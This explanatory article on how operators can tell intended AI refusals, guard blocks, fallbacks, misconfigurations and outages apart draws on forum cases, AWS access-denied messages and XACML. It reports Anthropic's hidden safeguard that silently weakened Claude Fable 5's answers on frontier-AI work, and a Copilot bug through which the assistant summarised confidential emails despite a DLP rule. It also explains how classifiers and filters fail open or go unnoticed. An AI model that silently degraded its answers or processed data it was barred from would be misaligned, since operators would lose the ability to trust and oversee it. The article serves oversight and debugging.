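# Making AI refusals and blocks legible to operators

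## Refusals, blocks and the four causes behind them

Companies that use an AI model usually surround it with automated checks, some run by the model's supplier and some by the company itself, and any of these checks can stop a request. The model can also write a refusal itself. When a request fails, operators have to work out whether a rule worked as intended or something broke. The message on the screen is often little help, because an intended refusal or block, a mistaken one, a wrong setting and an outage can all produce the same apology.

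An operator is the person or organisation that builds on, configures or runs an AI system. The developer trained the model, and the end users type the questions. Operators usually reach a model through a provider, which hosts it and answers requests over the network. OpenAI and Anthropic provide their own models, while Microsoft provides OpenAI's models, among others, through its Azure cloud. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a database or a payment system. A guard is any automated check that can stop, alter or reroute a request or an agent's action.

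### The path of a request

In an example with invented numbers, a hypothetical firm's assistant answers customers' questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds. It handles 10,000 requests a day through a provider's classifier, the firm's own filter and a tool permission policy, which together block about 110, or 1.1%. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting in June 2026 that more than 95% of sessions with its Claude Fable 5 model involved no rerouting to another model. The two rates are not directly comparable because a session can hold many requests.

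Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a leaking bottle of drain cleaner. The provider's input classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, checks the message first. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the classifiers grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a stop.

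If the message passes, the model writes a reply or declines to. The provider's output classifier then checks the reply, sometimes while it is still streaming to the user. Stopping a reply mid-stream can leave half a sentence on the screen. The operator's own filter runs next, and might look for customers' card numbers or for promises the firm does not want to make. Some operators also put a filter before the model.

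A refund also requires an action, which is subject to permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these rules deny an action, allow it or require a person's approval. The program enforces the rules, not the model, so Anthropic notes that instructions in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. The tool's response goes back to the model, which may then call another tool, so Microsoft lets operators place guards on an agent at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

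Different parties own the guards along this path, and a party can sometimes change a guard it does not own. The provider owns its classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure blocks content of medium severity and above by default, and any customer can change that threshold but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off. Anthropic sets its safeguards for each model and category, and organisations doing legitimate security or life sciences work can apply to a verification programme for looser safeguards. The developer shapes the model's own tendency to refuse through training, and an operator can influence it only through instructions. The operator owns its filter and tool rules outright.

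Control over filters is also divided within the operator's organisation. An employee needs one of two administrative roles to set minimum guard requirements across a firm's Azure deployments; most others can only see whether a deployment complies. Microsoft warns that an edit can take up to 30 minutes to apply, so someone could test a correct fix too early, see it fail and undo it. A programmer can also attach a header to a single request to override the deployment's filter, in which case the settings page would show a filter that wasn't applied to that request.

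### Refusal, block and fallback

A refusal happens when the model itself declines, in its own words. A block happens when a guard outside the model stops a request, a response or an action. A fallback happens when another model, usually a less capable one, answers the blocked request.

Providers do not use these terms consistently. Anthropic's API labels a classifier's stop a "refusal", though it is a block by the definition above. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three events: a classifier's stop arrives as a successful response with a special marker, an input that fails validation produces an error, and the model's own refusal looks like any other text. A monitor that counts only errors will therefore miss both classifier stops and the model's own refusals. On Azure, a blocked prompt returns an error, so the same event can count as a success with one provider and a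 failure with another.

Fallback sends a blocked request to another model, which softens the block but makes blocks harder to count. In Claude's apps, Opus 5.5 hands offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and shows a notice, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no substitute answer. Operators who build on the API have to switch fallback on themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a classifier's block triggers it, and operators still receive overload and server errors as usual. If the substitute model has reached its own rate limit, the operator receives the original block, so heavy traffic can raise the number of blocks even when policy and customer requests haven't changed. After a fallback, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, even if they are harmless.

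Refusals and blocks can be hard to tell apart, even with careful testing. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described sending GPT-4.1 the name of a Japanese cake, dorayaki, in two different scripts. One version got a normal answer, and the other got "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", although Yoshioka had turned off all the content filters. A support moderator said the model itself had probably refused, but in the same reply blamed an internal "risk classifier". The response also had the status "incomplete", which would be unexpected if the model had finished writing a refusal. The support thread ends without an answer about the cause.

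### The four causes

An operator facing a block needs to know its cause more than its type. The four possible causes are that a guard applied a policy as intended, a classifier made a mistake, someone configured a guard wrongly, or something malfunctioned.

OpenAI's service has returned the same error for several different causes. In August 2025 a customer sent GPT-5 the word "Hello" and received an error saying that the prompt might violate the usage policy. Six days later the same request still failed. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* (2025), OpenAI's support staff acknowledged that one "invalid prompt" message covered content rules, classifiers that look for misuse and restrictions on the customer's account. An outage can produce it too. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an incident of about 85 minutes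 on 29 July 2026 in which errors with this code rose. OpenAI gave no cause. A customer who hit the error during the incident could not tell from the code alone whether to rewrite the prompt or wait for the service to recover.

When a guard has applied a policy as intended, the operator should leave the guard alone. It can tell the user, change the request or, if it has a legitimate need, apply for an exception. The operator's own system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) may have triggered the block. For example, a prompt that tells the model to write its reasoning into a data field can set off Anthropic's classifier against reasoning extraction. Requests would then fail one after another, much as in an outage, and a programmer might well set them to retry automatically.

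A retry loop that is sensible for a timeout is an expensive mistake for these blocks, and it can turn one customer's bad request into an outage for everybody. Anthropic charges for blocks in this category even when the model has produced nothing, and every blocked request counts against the operator's traffic limit. OpenAI responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email, and if they continue, usually past seven days, it ends the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that, for its models with the strongest hacking abilities, an operator that does not identify its users individually may have access suspended for all of them.

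A false block occurs when a classifier mistakenly stops something that the policy was meant to allow. Rota (2026) reported a clear example in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*. A public-health assistant, built to answer vaccine questions using government sources, could tell patients whether vaccines were safe, but when they asked whether vaccines cause autism, Azure's filter blocked the question before the model could correct the claim. People replying on the forum treated this as a false positive, although nobody there published an inspection of the classifier's output.

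The remedy is to collect examples, send them to whoever owns the classifier, and seek a narrow adjustment that covers the mistaken cases. An operator that takes the mistake for policy will drop a service it was entitled to offer, in this case to the patients who most needed the answer. One that takes it for a wrong setting will loosen the threshold for a whole category. Anthropic's billing is a rough guide to how likely a mistake is. Anthropic charges for early blocks in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction because its false positive rates are lowest there, but not for those in cybersecurity. There is therefore somewhat more reason to suspect a mistake in a cybersecurity block.

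Misconfiguration means that a setting makes a guard behave differently from the policy its owner intended, so that it blocks too much or too little. In Claude Code, for example, a rule denying every command for Amazon's cloud overrides a narrower rule that allows one harmless command, because deny rules always take precedence. In Azure, a guard configuration assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so tool calls go unscanned if the new configuration omits them. Labels can also mislead operators. Microsoft's overview of its guards describes the "High" setting as the most restrictive, but its instructions for configuring filters show that this setting filters only high-severity content, so an operator who chose it for strictness would get the most lenient of the ordinary settings.

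The provider may also have a wrong setting that the operator cannot see. In April 2026, He (2026) described in *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded* a deployment that had begun to refuse even "hi", though neither the code nor the instructions had changed, and asked whether content filtering could be disabled altogether. A support moderator later attributed the fault to a severity threshold in Microsoft's own filtering system, set to "high" for the GPT-5 series, and noted that switching off a web search tool had fixed the problem. This explanation is weak, since a high threshold should let more through. But if it is roughly right, disabling the filters would have removed a working protection because of one bad value. It would be better to restore the setting, then check what was wrongly blocked or allowed while the bad value was in place.

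In a malfunction, the guard or something it depends on has failed, perhaps because it timed out, crashed or ran short of capacity. The policy and settings may both be sound, so an operator should report the fault, retry at increasing intervals and leave the rules as they are. The failure may be in an outside service the operator uses. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records about a day and a half of raised error rates, on 1 and 2 November 2025, in a service that checks text for harmful content. Any filter that relied on it could have failed without anyone changing a rule. Claude Code reports this kind of failure more plainly. When its automatic reviewer cannot reach a verdict, the message reads "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety", which Anthropic files under server errors.

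Without such a label, people tend to blame the policy. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, described an assistant that refused to book medical appointments even though its violence and self-harm filters were at their most lenient ordinary setting. One reply on the forum recommended switching off attack detection, and a Microsoft moderator suggested applying for access to disable content filtering. Both changes would have weakened the operator's safeguards, but moving the deployment to a neighbouring data-centre region fixed the problem. Nobody established why, though a staggered update and a capacity shortage are equally plausible.

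### Blocked or passed, visible or silent

In the cases so far, the operator knew that something had happened. Often the operator doesn't know, and the same four causes can also explain why a request went through when it should not have. There are four cases, depending on whether the request was blocked or passed and whether the operator can see what the guard did.

| | Visible | Silent |
|---|---|---|
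| Blocked | The operator receives an error, a marked response or notice of a fallback. | A guard stops, weakens or reroutes the request, and nothing tells the operator so. |
| Passed | A record shows that the guard ran and allowed the request, or that it did not run. | The request goes through although the guard did not run or did not apply its rule, and nothing says so. |

A silent block can be deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard made the model less effective at certain AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after criticism and decided to make the safeguard visible. While it was hidden, an operator who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it or the model was bad at the task.

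Silent passes are usually accidents. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) describes attaching a filter to a model, building an agent on that model and trying to trigger every category, but the filter never acted. A support moderator judged the set-up correct. The filter worked in the test window but apparently not when an agent called the model, so anyone who checked only the test window would have deployed the agent believing it was protected.

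Whether a failure is visible or silent depends partly on where the operator looks. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered (engineers call this failing open) and the response carries the usual success code. The response also includes a note that the filter did not run, so the failure is silent only for operators whose software doesn't read that note.

Operators can be as puzzled when a filter starts allowing requests as when it blocks them. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Lee (2026) reported in January that Azure's filter had been blocking requests for news about technology and about Yemen as severe violence. It now rated them low and let them through, although Lee had changed nothing. Lee asked whether the filter had improved, degraded or temporarily slipped. Microsoft replied with settings that blocked sensitive prompts as designed, but didn't answer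 that question. The old blocks look like mistakes, at least for the technology news, but a filter that had become less sensitive would also have let these requests through.

The invented firm is in a similar position every day. It can count its 110 blocks because its guards report them, but it can't tell from the total how many were mistakes, bad settings or faults. Any silent blocks and silent passes are among the other 9,890 requests, which its records show as ordinary traffic.

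## How silent blocks and silent passes mislead operators

In the first half of 2026, customers could not see what the guards in two companies' products were doing. Anthropic deliberately built a silent block into Claude Fable 5 as a hidden safeguard. In Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a programming error caused a silent pass, and the assistant summarised emails that customers had told it to leave alone.

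### Weakened answers from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. New classifiers screened for requests on four subjects. Requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) went to the older Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. For requests about the fourth subject, developing frontier (the most capable) language models, Fable itself would keep answering and the user would see no notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the next day, reproduces the original passage describing this design.

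Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. None of these has to be visible in the response, so an operator would presumably have seen a normal success code and a plausible answer from the model it had asked for. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic had ruled that out in its own text.

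The safeguard may have been easier to notice during development. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of distress. The launched version showed no more of those signs than the unmodified model.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard targeted work such as building the systems that train large models, or designing chips for them, so a shop's assistant would probably never have triggered it. If the affected traffic had been spread evenly, the invented firm would have had three of its 10,000 daily requests affected. The organisations that were affected could have lost a much larger share of their requests. If they made up 0.1% of the total and sent an average amount of traffic, that share would be 30% (0.03 divided by 0.1). If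 they sent ten times the average, which is plausible for companies that build AI models, it would be 3%.

Nobody is known to have discovered the safeguard by noticing a bad answer. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage in the system card. Someone who read only the launch post would have been misled, because Anthropic listed the other three subjects there but left out the fourth, while promising to inform users of every fallback.

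Criticism began within hours of the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Other critics objected only to the restriction being hidden. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep competitors from using its model this way but calls the original design a serious mistake.

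The objections persuaded Anthropic to end the secrecy but not the restriction. On 10 June the company said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and operators using the API would receive a reason. Anthropic rewrote the system card the next day. It defended the restriction to Quiroz-Gutierrez partly on grounds of national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries who might use Claude to optimise their own chips.

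In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because people can probe it. It said a hidden one could be narrower and ship quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson warned Goldman to expect more false positives after the safeguard became visible. A user soon reported one in the comments under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, describing being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The user said that the work was of high quality and that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

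That is one anecdote, and there was little time to collect more about the visible version. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models was suspended on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive.

The hidden safeguard seems to have been unusual. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and listed the safeguard among a few choices that appeared specific to Anthropic. The comparison is weak evidence about what other companies do, because a developer that wanted to hide such a safeguard completely would also leave it out of the card.

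### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using an organisation's own emails, documents and chats. The organisation can combine two controls to keep some of this material away from Copilot. A sensitivity label marks a message or file as, for example, Confidential, and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy sets out what may happen to labelled items. Under the rule involved in this fault, Copilot was not supposed to process items labelled Confidential.

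Microsoft (2025) announced the control for emails in June 2025, with general availability planned for that August. In early 2026, customers found Copilot summarising labelled emails anyway. In service notice CW1226324, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected.

In a statement reported in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the exposed messages were written by the user and stored in those folders in the desktop version of Outlook. It added that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This limits the harm considerably, but the exposed messages may also have contained other people's words, since a sent message presumably includes its whole thread, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed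 confidential user emails to Copilot* points out.

An administrator who checked the configuration would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the code that was supposed to apply the rule. The emails had their labels, and the rule was switched on with the right condition and action. Microsoft told ITPro that its "data protection policies remained intact", which was true of the settings.

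A quick test could also have been misleading. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after the fix. The tester sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. In January, before the fix, the same test would probably have exposed the fault, because the sender's copy of a message goes to Sent Items, which the fault affected. But if the tester had asked from the recipient's account, where the message was in the inbox, Copilot would have correctly refused and the control would have seemed to work.

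The control also excluded some labelled items by design. It covered only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so Copilot could summarise an older confidential email without malfunctioning. Its coverage of files was also incomplete, and Microsoft scheduled an extension to all storage locations, including a computer's own disk, for April and May 2026 (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*). An operator who saw a labelled item in a summary would therefore have had to check whether the control covered that item before calling the summary a fault.

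The public record gives these dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem. |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues the notice. Within three hours it has identified a code issue and begun deploying a fix. |
| 10 February | Microsoft is still rolling out the fix. |
| 18 February | The news site BleepingComputer brings the fault to public attention. Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users. |
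| 20 February | The fix has reached most of the affected environments. |

Counting from 21 January, Microsoft took 13 days to acknowledge the fault and about 30 days to get the fix to most customers. The fault may have started earlier. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* notes that it is unclear whether 21 January is the date of the update that broke the control or of the first complaint. Office365ITPros asked whether the error had always existed. If it had, some customers could have been exposed since the control became available in the second half of 2025, months before anyone reported the fault.

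Microsoft's notice did little to alert people. It described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suggests that this bland wording helped the problem go largely unnoticed for two weeks. An administrator skimming service notices could easily have taken it for a complaint about the quality of summaries. A specialist in these products who writes for Office365ITPros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, even though the notice listed the writer's own organisation as affected.

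The size of the exposure is also unknown. TechInformed found that public copies of the notice left out how many customers or emails were involved. TahawulTech reported that the notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health service staff in England, but the National Health Service said no patient information had been exposed.

### Wrong explanations and false assurance

The two faults would have led operators into different mistakes. A team might ask Fable 5 to help design a system for training a large model and get a mediocre plan. The team knows the plan is poor, so it might rewrite the prompt or supply more examples. If the next answer is no better, it might conclude that Fable is weak at this kind of engineering. If a rewritten prompt happens not to trigger the classifier, the answer improves and the team credits its new wording. Both explanations are reasonable given what the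 team can see.

Evaluators can make the same error, because a safeguard can change a model's score without changing the model. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and it scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while Fable scored 84.3. Anthropic explains that Fable scored slightly lower on certain tests because some tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. It could explain the difference because it had run both configurations and knew about the fallbacks. An outside team with access only to Fable would have seen just the lower score, and if the safeguard had been silent, the team would have had no fallbacks to count.

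Published statistics can mislead in the same way. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic gave a figure of 95% for sessions without fallback and said that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. But the hidden safeguard did not use fallback, so any session it weakened would have been counted as unaffected. Probably very few sessions were misclassified, but Anthropic's statement would have wrongly reassured any affected operator who consulted it that its sessions were running at full strength.

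The silence also affected people whose requests may never have triggered the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that friends of the author who work on AI safety could not tell whether their research would trigger it, and hesitated to use Fable at all. If the safeguard had been visible, they would have found out after a few requests.

In the Copilot case, by contrast, most operators had no bad result to explain. The summaries were presumably useful and often contained exactly what the reader wanted. Harry Mylonas, a governance specialist quoted by The Stack, argued that most executives believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a label. An organisation would have kept relying on the rule, perhaps telling an auditor that Copilot could not access confidential mail, or letting its legal department use the assistant because of that protection. Such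 decisions accumulate while the protection is failing, and fixing it does not undo them.

The work after discovery also differs. A team affected by the Fable safeguard could rerun its evaluation and discard the conclusions it had drawn about the model. But it would not know which answers to distrust, because Anthropic's announcement promised notice of future interventions and did not mention requests the safeguard had already weakened. A Copilot customer had to find out what the assistant had read and whether anyone had passed on its summaries, for instance by pasting one into a report. Without a firm start date for the problem, the customer could not be sure how far back to look.

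### Records that could have exposed the faults

The best evidence of the Fable safeguard was a record of the classifier's verdict on each request and what Anthropic then did to the answer, which only Anthropic could have held. The company could estimate the share of traffic and of organisations affected, so it could evidently count flagged requests, but it didn't give operators the individual verdicts. They had only their prompts, the answers and perhaps some test scores.

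Those could support a suspicion at most. An operator could give the same tasks to another model, but a difference between two models has many possible causes. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how well a determined organisation could detect weakened answers. One thought a well-resourced state would work out the pattern within hours and treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full-strength work on these subjects could easily recognise a weakened answer. The second commenter's point is stronger for ordinary operators, who had no unrestricted version for comparison. They needed a marker in the response, which the reversal supplied by adding a reason on the API.

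Copilot customers had better evidence. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, Microsoft stores users' prompts, Copilot's responses, and citations to the information behind each response, and administrators can search them. In principle, an administrator could have looked for responses that cited sent or draft emails and checked whether those emails carried the Confidential label. But each record looked normal on its own. The fault would have appeared only when someone compared the citation with the label, and administrators had no obvious reason to do that before the first report.

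A log of blocked items would have been much less useful. When the guard failed to stop an email, there was no block to log. The operator would have had to notice that blocks on sent mail were rarer than expected. Even that may have been impossible at first. According to the Microsoft announcement reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), the preview of the email control came without alerts, audit records or policy simulation, which shows what a rule would do before it is enforced. It's unclear whether the finished version had these features by January 2026.

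Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, argues that the deeper problem was that Microsoft controlled the assistant, the guard and the evidence. Freestone writes that customers had no independent way to know the guard had failed and found out when Microsoft told them weeks later. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells a separate layer of control, and the argument is overstated. Some customers found the failure themselves, since they reported it before Microsoft's notice, and administrators could search the stored responses. But Microsoft held those responses too, and only Microsoft could inspect the code or count the affected organisations. To have evidence from outside Microsoft's systems, a customer would have had to create it in advance, for example by recording the results of its own tests.

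The security writer Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends testing how Copilot handles confidential content and sending its activity logs to a security monitoring system. Testing would have caught this fault if it had covered the affected folders. Monitoring for unusual activity probably would not have, because summarising a user's sent mail is normal Copilot activity. To detect the fault, the system would also need data on which emails were off limits.

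### Whether silent passes are worse

People often argue that silent passes are worse than silent blocks because nobody complains about them. This seems reasonable, since people who get what they asked for usually have no motive to report it, unlike people whose requests fail.

These two cases do not fit the argument well. Customers did complain about Copilot, which is how the fault was discovered. They could recognise it because the summaries contained text they had written themselves in messages marked confidential. But word of the problem reached other operators slowly, because Microsoft took 13 days to issue a notice and two more weeks passed before the problem became widely known.

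The Fable case fits the argument awkwardly because the outcry was about a published policy, and none of the published accounts describes anyone tracing a particular poor answer to the safeguard. If Anthropic had left the passage out of its system card, the safeguard might have gone unnoticed for a long time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users can't report a false positive if they don't know their request was flagged, so the developer loses feedback it would use to improve its classifier's accuracy. The scope of the safeguard could also grow, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a general decline in the model.

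People sometimes complain about a hidden loss of quality when it affects enough of them. Goldman recalls a wave of complaints earlier in 2026 after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways that developers said had made it worse. A safeguard limited to 0.03% of traffic is far less likely to produce such a wave, because the users it affected would be few and scattered, and each would have a more obvious plausible explanation for the problem.

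So silent blocks can suppress complaints as effectively as silent passes, and two cases cannot establish which lasts longer. Silent passes may still be worse because the damage can be harder to undo. A weakened answer wastes time and can lead to a bad choice of model, but the operator can usually repeat the work. Once a guard has let confidential information out, nobody can take it back. The Copilot fault was a mild example, at least by Microsoft's account, because the person reading the summary already had access to the emails.

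Complaints are least likely when the person who makes the request is not the person the guard protects. Copilot users were partly protecting their own messages, so they had some reason to object. Suppose the invented firm's output filter stopped removing card numbers, and its assistant showed one customer another customer's details. The first customer might not notice or care, and the second would not know. The firm has to test a guard like that rather than wait for complaints, for instance by sending a harmless request that the guard should block.

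## What a denial should record

A denial record is the structured information that a guard saves and returns to the caller when it blocks something. Operators have to work from this record after a block. AI providers do not share a format for it, but operators can borrow from cloud computing, corporate access control and the internet's naming system, which have had to explain denials for much longer.

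### How AWS came to name the policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, checks requests against policies, documents that allow or deny particular actions. A large customer has many policies. Some apply to a single user or role. Others, called service control policies, limit what anyone in an account can do, and a central security team often manages them.

Before 2021, an AWS access denied error identified the user, the action and the resource, and little else. AWS has since lengthened the message twice. In an example from AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, a service control policy blocks a user called Matt from listing the roles in an account. The first row below applies the older format to the same request.

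| Version | Content of the error |
|---|---|
| Before the 2021 change | Matt "is not authorized to perform: iam:ListRoles" on a given resource |
| After the 2021 change | The same, plus "with an explicit deny in a service control policy" |
| After the 2026 change | The same again, plus the policy's identifier: `arn:aws:organizations::987654321098:policy/o-qv5af4abcd/service_control_policy/p-2kgnabcd` |

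Matt could not tell from the shortest version where to start. Pluralsight's *Fixing 5 Common AWS IAM Errors* describes a denial in this format with two possible causes: the user lacks permission to take on a role in another account, or that account's trust settings are wrong. The error is the same in both cases, though different administrators might have to fix them. When AWS announced the first change, it acknowledged that customers had been evaluating every policy in their environment.

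The policy type narrowed the search and showed whom to ask. AWS (2021) gave the example of a developer who cannot use a machine learning service, sees that a service control policy is responsible, and sends a ticket to the central security team. Tenable, a security company, found the new messages a significant improvement, but someone still had to find the policy and the statement inside it. Some messages were vaguer. One that AWS reproduces in a support article ends "with an explicit deny" and doesn't give the policy type.

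In January 2026 AWS (2026) added the policy's identifier to its denial messages, so an administrator can go straight to the right document. The identifier also helps with testing. If someone tests a ban and an unrelated rule blocks the request, a bare "denied" makes the ban look effective.

Amazon's storage service, S3, adopted the change on 13 August 2026. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) reports tests that used a separate storage bucket for each kind of denial, so that each denial had only one cause. The error included the policy's identifier when the policy was a separate document. When a rule was written directly into the settings of a role or bucket, the error gave only the type, because such rules have no identifier. Classmethod therefore advises customers who want easy investigations to keep prohibitions in separate policies. AI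 operators face the same choice, since a refund limit written into a program or system prompt has no identifier for an error to include.

Even the newest message identifies the policy but not the statement that matched. If several types of policy deny the same request, the message includes only one of them, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, so an administrator who removes that prohibition may find that another policy still denies the request. The identifier also has no version number, so if somebody edits the policy before the investigation starts, the identifier leads to text that did not cause the denial.

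### Prohibited or merely not permitted

The words "explicit deny" in Matt's error mean that an applicable policy contains a Deny statement, according to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*. AWS also refuses requests by default, so a denial is implicit when no applicable policy contains either a Deny or an Allow statement.

AWS illustrates implicit and explicit denials with one policy for its identity service. The policy allows actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies those ending in "Report". A user who tries to create a new policy gets an implicit denial, since nothing allows that action. Trying "GetOrganizationsAccessReport" results in an explicit denial, even though the name begins with "Get", because a Deny always overrides an Allow.

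Adding the missing permission fixes an implicit denial but not an explicit one. Somebody wrote the prohibition behind an explicit denial, so the sensible next step is to ask its owner why. An implicit denial may only mean that nobody considered the action, which is common with new tools. AWS distinguishes implicit denials with the wording "because no [policy type] policy allows" the action. The message doesn't include a policy identifier because there is none to give.

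This is good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of what anyone intended. A cautious security team may permit a short list of actions and intend everything else to be implicitly denied. A Deny that covers every action name ending in "Report" can block an action that AWS adds years later and the policy's author never considered.

AWS includes the policy's identifier only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy. It describes this as a way to limit the flow of information. The identifier in Matt's error contains an account number and an organisation's identifier, and other policies have descriptive names such as "DeveloperPermissionBoundary". Outsiders who received these could learn something about a company's defences just by triggering errors. Insiders get the identifier but need separate permission to read the policy's contents.

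Classmethod tested this limit on a publicly readable bucket by adding a policy that denied access to one file. A request without credentials got only "Access Denied", while a signed-in member of the organisation got the full identifier. AWS has also gradually made denial details available to more people. Its *Amazon S3 extends additional context for HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages* (2025) announced that S3 would give the policy type and the reason for denial across accounts in the same organisation. One decision can therefore produce a detailed record for administrators and a short notice for everyone else.

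### Four outcomes instead of two

AWS's messages mostly explain cases in which the check itself worked. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing and evaluating access policies, also provides for checks that fail. It separates the component that decides from the component that enforces the decision. The deciding component returns one of four outcomes:

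- **Permit:** the request may go ahead.
- **Deny:** a policy forbids the request.
- **NotApplicable:** no policy covers the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the component could not evaluate the request, for example because information was missing, the network failed or the policy contained a syntax error.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that no longer depends on one data format, keeps the same four.

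The enforcing component still has to allow or block the request. A "deny-biased" component blocks everything except a Permit, so it fails closed, and a "permit-biased" one blocks only a Deny, so it fails open. Blocking a request that could not be evaluated is often the safer choice. But if the record shows only that the request was blocked, an operator can't tell whether the outcome was a Deny or something else, such as a failed evaluation.

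Suppose the invented firm's refund rule applies to a tool called "refund", and a software update renames the tool "issue_refund". Because of this misconfiguration, the rule no longer matches anything, the outcome is NotApplicable, and a deny-biased system stops every refund. On another day, a malfunction keeps the order database from responding, so the rule has no amount to compare with its limit, and the outcome is Indeterminate. If the log shows "Deny" both times, the firm sees only a jump in blocked refunds. It might conclude that customers have started asking for too much money, or raise the refund limit, and neither would help.

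When several policies apply, XACML's "deny-unless-permit" procedure returns Permit if any of them permits and Deny in every other case, including errors. OASIS considers it particularly useful at the top level because it always gives a definite answer. That is reasonable for enforcement, but a system that uses it should also log each policy's result. Another procedure, "deny-overrides", preserves some errors but returns Deny if any policy denies, even if another failed to evaluate. A broken policy could therefore go unnoticed as long as a working one denies the same requests.

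The outcomes match the causes only roughly. NotApplicable may be what the owner wanted, like an implicit denial on AWS. Indeterminate may come from a misconfiguration, such as a typing error in the policy, rather than an outage. XACML's status codes for missing information, syntax errors and processing errors help, though a syntax error can be in either the policy or the request. The code for missing information is the most useful to a caller, because the response can list what is missing and the caller can add it and try again. The component is not allowed to ask for a value that the caller has already supplied, so the exchange has to end.

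If a system instead treats NotApplicable as permission, requests that no rule covers pass silently. OASIS notes that many web servers do this, and warns that one web address can have several spellings. If a rule recognises only one spelling, a request that uses another gets through. At the firm, a permit-biased system would approve every refund, whatever the amount, after the tool's name changed.

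Even four outcomes do not show every check that went wrong. By default, XACML treats a missing value as an empty set, not as an error. OASIS describes a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the credit information is unavailable, the policy may return an ordinary Permit. The policy's author has to mark the information as mandatory to get an Indeterminate instead.

### Who imposed the block

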